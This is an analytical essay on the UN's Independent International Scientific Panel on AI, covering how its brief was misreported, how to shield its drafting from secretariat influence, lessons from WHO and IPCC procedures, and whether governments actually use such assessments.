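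The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its web page that it reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power "rather than issuing recommendations". But UN News, the UN's own news service, reported that the Panel had "called on Monday for AI safeguards to be adapted". The wording probably came from Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". If so, UN News had attributed one member's opinion to the whole Panel by the end of the day.

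The Panel suggested only that AI safety "may be becoming" a question of collective security, and not just one for companies to manage, but the Hindustan Times wrote that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The newspaper also attributed to the report a line from the press release, that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". The release lists ODET staff as its contacts and does not indicate whether the forty members approved its wording. A secretariat can make a cautious brief sound like a position paper without changing the brief itself, so members need to control the press release as well.

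Guterres issued a statement strongly supporting the brief the day it appeared, according to dpa-AFX. He also welcomed a declaration in which 22 countries said AI must remain under human control. He noted a call for states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

It would be worrying if the Secretary-General's office had shaped the brief, but his quick welcome does not show that it did. A Secretary-General would normally welcome the work of a panel whose members he had proposed. Because ODET sees drafts, his staff could have prepared a statement in advance without asking for any changes. The quick response mainly shows that the brief suited him. His reaction to an unwelcome brief, such as one concluding that a UN forum had achieved little, would be much better evidence of how the UN treats the Panel's independence.

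The endorsement could still mislead readers into assuming that the Panel supports the institution too. The Panel observes on its web page that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a reason to share information about incidents, but it gives little reason to have an institution that sets standards. Incident databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already make some of this information available.

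### How the World Health Organization changed its methods

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a more serious version of this problem, because its departments issue recommendations to governments as part of their job. For *Use of Evidence in WHO Recommendations*, a study in *The Lancet*, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) interviewed department directors or their delegates and examined a sample of their reports. They found that the departments relied heavily on experts in the relevant medical specialty. The departments rarely used systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by a method the reviewers set in advance, although WHO guidance had called for such reviews since 2003.

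The participation of outside experts had not made the recommendations sound. A department could invite specialists who shared its outlook and publish their opinions without overruling an expert or altering a sentence. The same could happen at the UN Panel if staff decided which questions members saw and which outside researchers they heard from.

WHO responded by creating a Guidelines Review Committee in 2007. A department must now show the committee its plan before starting and the finished guideline before publishing. It must also set its questions in advance, obtain systematic reviews, collect declarations of interest and grade the evidence.

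Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten earlier ones. The average score for rigour rose from 31 to 68 percent, and the score for editorial independence rose from 21 to 74 percent, although these scores depend heavily on what a document reports about its own methods. Interviews also showed that some departments were deliberately bypassing the procedures.

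*World Health Organization Recommendations Are Often Strong Based on Low Confidence in Effect Estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) found that more than half of the strong recommendations it examined rested on evidence that WHO itself had graded low or very low. WHO may have had good reasons for some of these, such as when a treatment was cheap and the disease deadly. Grading allowed outsiders to count how often departments made strong recommendations on weak evidence, though it did not stop departments from making them.

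The UN Panel could treat the few sentences about institutions in its reports in the same way. Before anyone wrote about a UN platform, the members would agree on a question, such as which existing forums have led AI developers to share safety information. Someone would then look for evidence on several possible hosts, and the members would grade it. The Panel might still conclude that a UN platform is promising, but readers would know how good the evidence was, and a drafter who favoured one answer would have had less room to insert it.

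### What each safeguard would prevent

Safeguards on drafting either stop someone from influencing the text or help readers find out that it happened.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would only reveal, or would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Split reporting lines | Orders from ODET or the university to change the content | Misses a drafter who softens a sentence on her own initiative |
| Published drafts and replies to comments | Little directly, though people may take more care if they expect readers | Reveals what changed and the stated reason, but misses a request by telephone |
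| Named drafters | Little directly | Reveals who worked on a passage, but not who proposed its main idea |
| A firewall between staff and scientific work | Comments on unpublished text by officials who also make policy | Misses the drafters' own preferences |
| Staff whom the Panel hires | A drafter's fear that an unwelcome sentence will cost her a UN career | Misses a slant towards the members who hire her |

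The Panel's split reporting lines already guard against open interference, but they do less to stop a drafter who hopes for another UN contract from writing what she guesses her next manager would like to read.

Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and ODET. They argue that transparency only reveals influence, while structural separation limits it. This is mostly right, but separation has drawbacks. ODET has to know when a text will be ready and how long it will be, so that someone can arrange translation and printing. A sensible firewall would give ODET that information but keep the text from officials with policy duties until the Panel's members had approved it.

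A firewall around ODET would also leave the drafters inside it with the Panel's members. If the drafters slanted the text, the firewall would make this harder for outsiders to see, so the Panel would still need to publish its drafts. It could do this after the final version appears, so that members could change their minds during drafting without press coverage. The Panel's promise to keep earlier versions of the September brief online is a start, but it covers only changes made after publication, when most of the drafting is over.

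The Panel could name its drafters more precisely with almost no extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its contributors, the chair's advisers and the secretariat separately, and gives the months when two advisers held that role before becoming consultants. Listing drafters by chapter would be better still. This might make junior staff a target for lobbyists or angry officials, so the Panel should name the responsible member beside each drafter.

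The Panel could best protect its drafters from pressure within the UN by hiring them itself, but this is the hardest safeguard to arrange because the Panel has no budget of its own. It would be more realistic to leave the drafters on the university's payroll and let a small committee of Panel members choose them, assess their work and decide whether to renew their contracts. The committee should include members other than the co-chairs, or the drafters will learn to please the two people who already have the most influence.

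Two rules would help, and members could adopt both without anyone's permission before the next annual report in May 2027. First, members could write any passage about the UN's own role themselves, since these passages are short and the staff have the most at stake in them. Second, they could vote separately on any sentence that gives advice without citing evidence, and delete it unless a clear majority supports it. Such a sentence would then need active support to stay in, whereas under broad consensus it stays if nobody objects.

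## Whether governments use reports they do not control

The rules that keep officials out of a report may also give them less reason to read it. A government that had no say in the questions may think the experts answered the wrong ones. If its delegates never agreed to the text, nobody can embarrass it later by quoting it. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, warns in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that complete isolation from governments can make findings "irrelevant to policymakers". A stronger claim is that governments will ignore any panel they do not control.

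### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Much of the research on this question starts from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003). Cash and colleagues studied why people act on some scientific advice but not other advice, and concluded that advice works best when its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Advice is credible if the evidence and reasoning are sound, relevant if it bears on a decision the users face, and legitimate if the users think the experts worked fairly and took account of people with different values and interests.

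Users may disagree about all three. A study that one ministry trusts may look to another like the work of a rival's scientists.

Improving a report in one respect can make it worse in another. If the UN Panel let governments edit its text, reluctant states might consider it more legitimate, but scientists would trust it less. Two years of review would make its findings more credible, but many would be out of date by publication. Some changes, though, can improve a report in every respect. An expert who has tested AI in rural clinics could make a chapter on health more accurate, more useful to poor countries and fairer in their view.

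Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper that applies their ideas to eruption warnings. Their work covered subjects as varied as El Niño forecasts in southern Africa and North Atlantic fisheries, but case studies can't show how much each quality matters. A researcher who already knows that farmers ignored a forecast can easily conclude that they found it irrelevant or unfair. Farmers also want a good forecast, whereas a foreign ministry may prefer that a finding did not exist.

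Cash and colleagues recommend communication between experts and decision-makers, translation of technical language, and mediation when the two sides disagree. None of this requires giving governments a veto. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, which uses Cash and colleagues' framework, describes the organisation's staff as doing this work. The UN Panel's briefings to the General Assembly could serve the same purpose.

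### What governments did with climate and ozone assessments

A government can cite a report or endorse its findings without changing policy because of it. The report has changed policy only if the government does something it would not otherwise have done. This change is what matters to people at risk, but it is hard to prove that a report caused it, because governments often cite reports to support decisions they have already made.

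In its 2007 report on limiting climate change, the IPCC estimated that developed countries would have to cut emissions to 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 to meet an ambitious target. Negotiators cited the relevant pages in a footnote to the plan they adopted in Bali that December. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on that range when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 percent by the end of 2020. The Dutch government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam early to help comply.

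The range came from a chapter of the report, not from the summary that governments had approved line by line. Governments therefore never approved the wording of a finding that later forced one of them to act. The court did give weight to states' repeated endorsement of the range, but states endorsed it in separate negotiations, after the experts had finished writing.

Governments can also approve a summary and then decline to endorse the report. They approved the summary of the report on 1.5 degrees of warming in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a sentence that would have "welcomed" the report. British ministers had asked their climate advisers for a new long-term target a week after the report came out, and Parliament adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050 the following June. All five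 governments had been able to edit the summary, but their responses seem to have depended much more on what they already wanted from climate policy.

The ozone panels probably have the best record of any assessment, and governments don't approve their wording. The 1987 treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. After the first full set of assessments in 1989, the parties agreed to end use of these chemicals by 2000, and after the next set they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries.

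Ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could profit from selling substitutes. But the experts also helped by telling governments which substitutes worked. The AI bodies have given governments much more evidence that safeguards are inadequate than evidence of which ones work and what they cost.

### What states wanted from the UN Panel

According to Oweke, developing countries negotiating the Panel's terms wanted only a "tenuous link" for governments, not the IPCC's procedure, and countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" even that link.

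In Cash and colleagues' terms, the richer states worried mainly about credibility, and the developing countries about legitimacy and relevance. The difference is partly due to resources. If the Panel ignores a question that interests Britain, Britain can ask its own AI Security Institute. A country without such an institute has few other sources to consult, so it has more reason to want a say in what the Panel studies.

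The same concerns came up at the appointment meeting in February 2026. According to the United Nations, China's delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and govern AI, as a "core issue". Britain's delegate argued that trust in the Panel's independence was essential if its reports were "to be widely utilized". He asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

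The Assembly held a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one. It had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes. This time the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the panel's Russian member. The 117 states in favour included Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

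The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. Spain's delegate said that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. Secretary-General Guterres defended the Panel as a way for states with little technological capacity to take part on an equal footing.

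These replies are better arguments for international cooperation than for this Panel, but the complaint about authority is easy to answer, since the Panel can't make rules for anyone. The worry about authoritarian influence is more serious, but giving governments control over the text would increase that influence, because under the IPCC's procedure China and Russia could hold up any sentence. The United States could not have had such a veto unless its rivals had one too.

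### The United States and three kinds of assessment

In early 2026 the United States withdrew or withheld support from three assessment bodies that gave it very different amounts of control. On 7 January President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, where it could object to any sentence of a summary. The second International AI Safety Report, on which American officials had been able to comment, was published on 3 February without American support. On 12 February the United States voted against the appointment of the UN Panel, where it had no formal say over the text.

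Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but declined to sign the final version. Neither he nor the Department of Commerce said whether the United States objected to the content or to international agreements in general. The timing makes the second explanation more likely, though both could be true.

It is also unclear what a signature would have meant. According to the page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations and three international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes the report as "backed by" this panel. A government that nominates an adviser has not endorsed what the report says, though a journalist can easily turn the phrase into backing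 by thirty governments.

The American case shows that a veto doesn't guarantee commitment, but control may still matter to other governments. Saudi Arabia has taken part in the IPCC for decades while disputing many of its findings, and the power to object may be one reason it stays. If so, letting governments approve reports helps keep reluctant states in the process, though it doesn't necessarily mean they use the reports.

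### What happened at the Geneva Dialogue

The UN Panel's main chance to reach governments in 2026 was the Global Dialogue in Geneva. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour on 6 July for the Panel to present its Preliminary Report, followed immediately by two hours of high-level statements from governments. The Panel had published the report the previous Wednesday, so officials had two full working days to read it before the Dialogue opened on Monday. Most ministers had probably decided what to say before then.

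Governments also came to the meeting with their own priorities. Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found a similar pattern in the statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The statements offered little on how to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Universal access to AI was the recurring theme, and the analysis suggested it could lead to real commitments.

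On access, the Panel's report covers the concentration of computing power in two countries and the slow adoption of AI in the global south. The Dialogue co-chairs' later summary notes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. These calls fit the Panel's findings, but developing countries had been making the same demands long before the Panel existed. CADE's short description of the summary doesn't mention the Panel.

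The Dialogue is good evidence that governments listened to the Panel, but poor evidence that they used its report. It is little help in predicting whether they will ignore the next report, which they should have more time to read. If the Panel wants ministers to use that report, it would help to publish it at least a month before the Dialogue in May 2027 and to include more about the costs of different ways to widen access.

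The Panel also competes for governments' attention within the UN system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the UN launched a commission on AI in Geneva later that week, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission, whose subjects include access and trust, has no members from universities or civil society. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the Panel, signed an open letter criticising this. Heads of state who want advice on AI may well prefer the commission to the Panel, because it includes their peers and the companies that sell AI.

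### Twenty-two countries and one incident

The best candidate for a government decision that followed the Panel's work is a declaration that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched in New York on 21 September 2026. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in the same day. dpa-AFX reported that 22 countries signed the declaration, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gave 21, and Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) gave 20 and the European Union.

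Besides human control of AI and a possible international institution, the signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted states to report serious incidents to one another, but did not ask for a slowdown or pause. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, describes these terms and says the organisers cited the Hugging Face break-in to show why the terms were urgent.

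The declaration and the brief have much in common, but the brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, since more than twenty governments could hardly have negotiated a text on the day the Panel published. Some officials may have seen the Panel's draft or heard its members' views, but a simpler explanation is that the governments and the Panel were responding to the same break-in. The Preliminary Report may already have influenced governments in July, but showing this would require a negotiator's account or an early draft of the declaration that used the Panel's findings.

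Neither the United States nor China signed the agreement. Britain, France, Italy and Poland hadn't signed at the launch either, according to DCNews, although Germany's chancellor supported the plan. So a government may commission an assessment of AI risk, as Britain did, and still not sign an agreement to reduce it.

Stubb would prefer an institution inside the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. A link to the UN makes a body more legitimate to many developing countries and less legitimate to the current American government, and the Panel can do little about either effect.

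### Laws, a letter and another summit

One of the clearer cases of an AI assessment contributing to a law comes from California, which had no say over the assessment. In 2025 a group of experts convened by the state's governor published a report on frontier AI policy that cited the first full International AI Safety Report. That September California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The legislators refer to the expert group's recommendations in the law's opening findings. The International AI Safety Report was therefore at least part of the evidence behind the law, though its effect may have been small, since the group used many other sources and legislators had been debating such rules since 2024.

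Individual experts have continued to press governments directly. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Four days earlier the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

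Bengio is entitled to sign such a letter, and it gave governments a definite proposal to accept or refuse, which the Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to make. But his signature may make the Panel somewhat less credible. An American official who already suspects that the Panel exists to prepare the way for international regulation can now point out that its co-chair has asked for such regulation.

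In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he asked them to "begin discussions", which is much easier to do. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

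WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres cited recent outages, cyberattacks and warnings from leading AI developers as evidence that the risks were growing. Neither WAM nor dpa-AFX reports that he cited the Panel, though he may have, since short news stories leave out most of a speech. But if the official who proposed the Panel's members finds the companies' warnings more persuasive than the Panel's, other politicians probably will too.

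Governments could make such reports harder to ignore by promising to answer them. Britain did this for its climate advisers in the Climate Change Act of 2008. Ministers can't edit the advisers' annual progress report, and they must publish a response to it. They must also explain why if they set an emissions limit different from the one the advisers recommend. When the Assembly reviews the UN Panel's terms in 2027, it could ask states for written replies to the main findings before each Dialogue. Some replies would be empty and some governments would send none, but anyone could see which findings a government had accepted and whether it had done anything about them.
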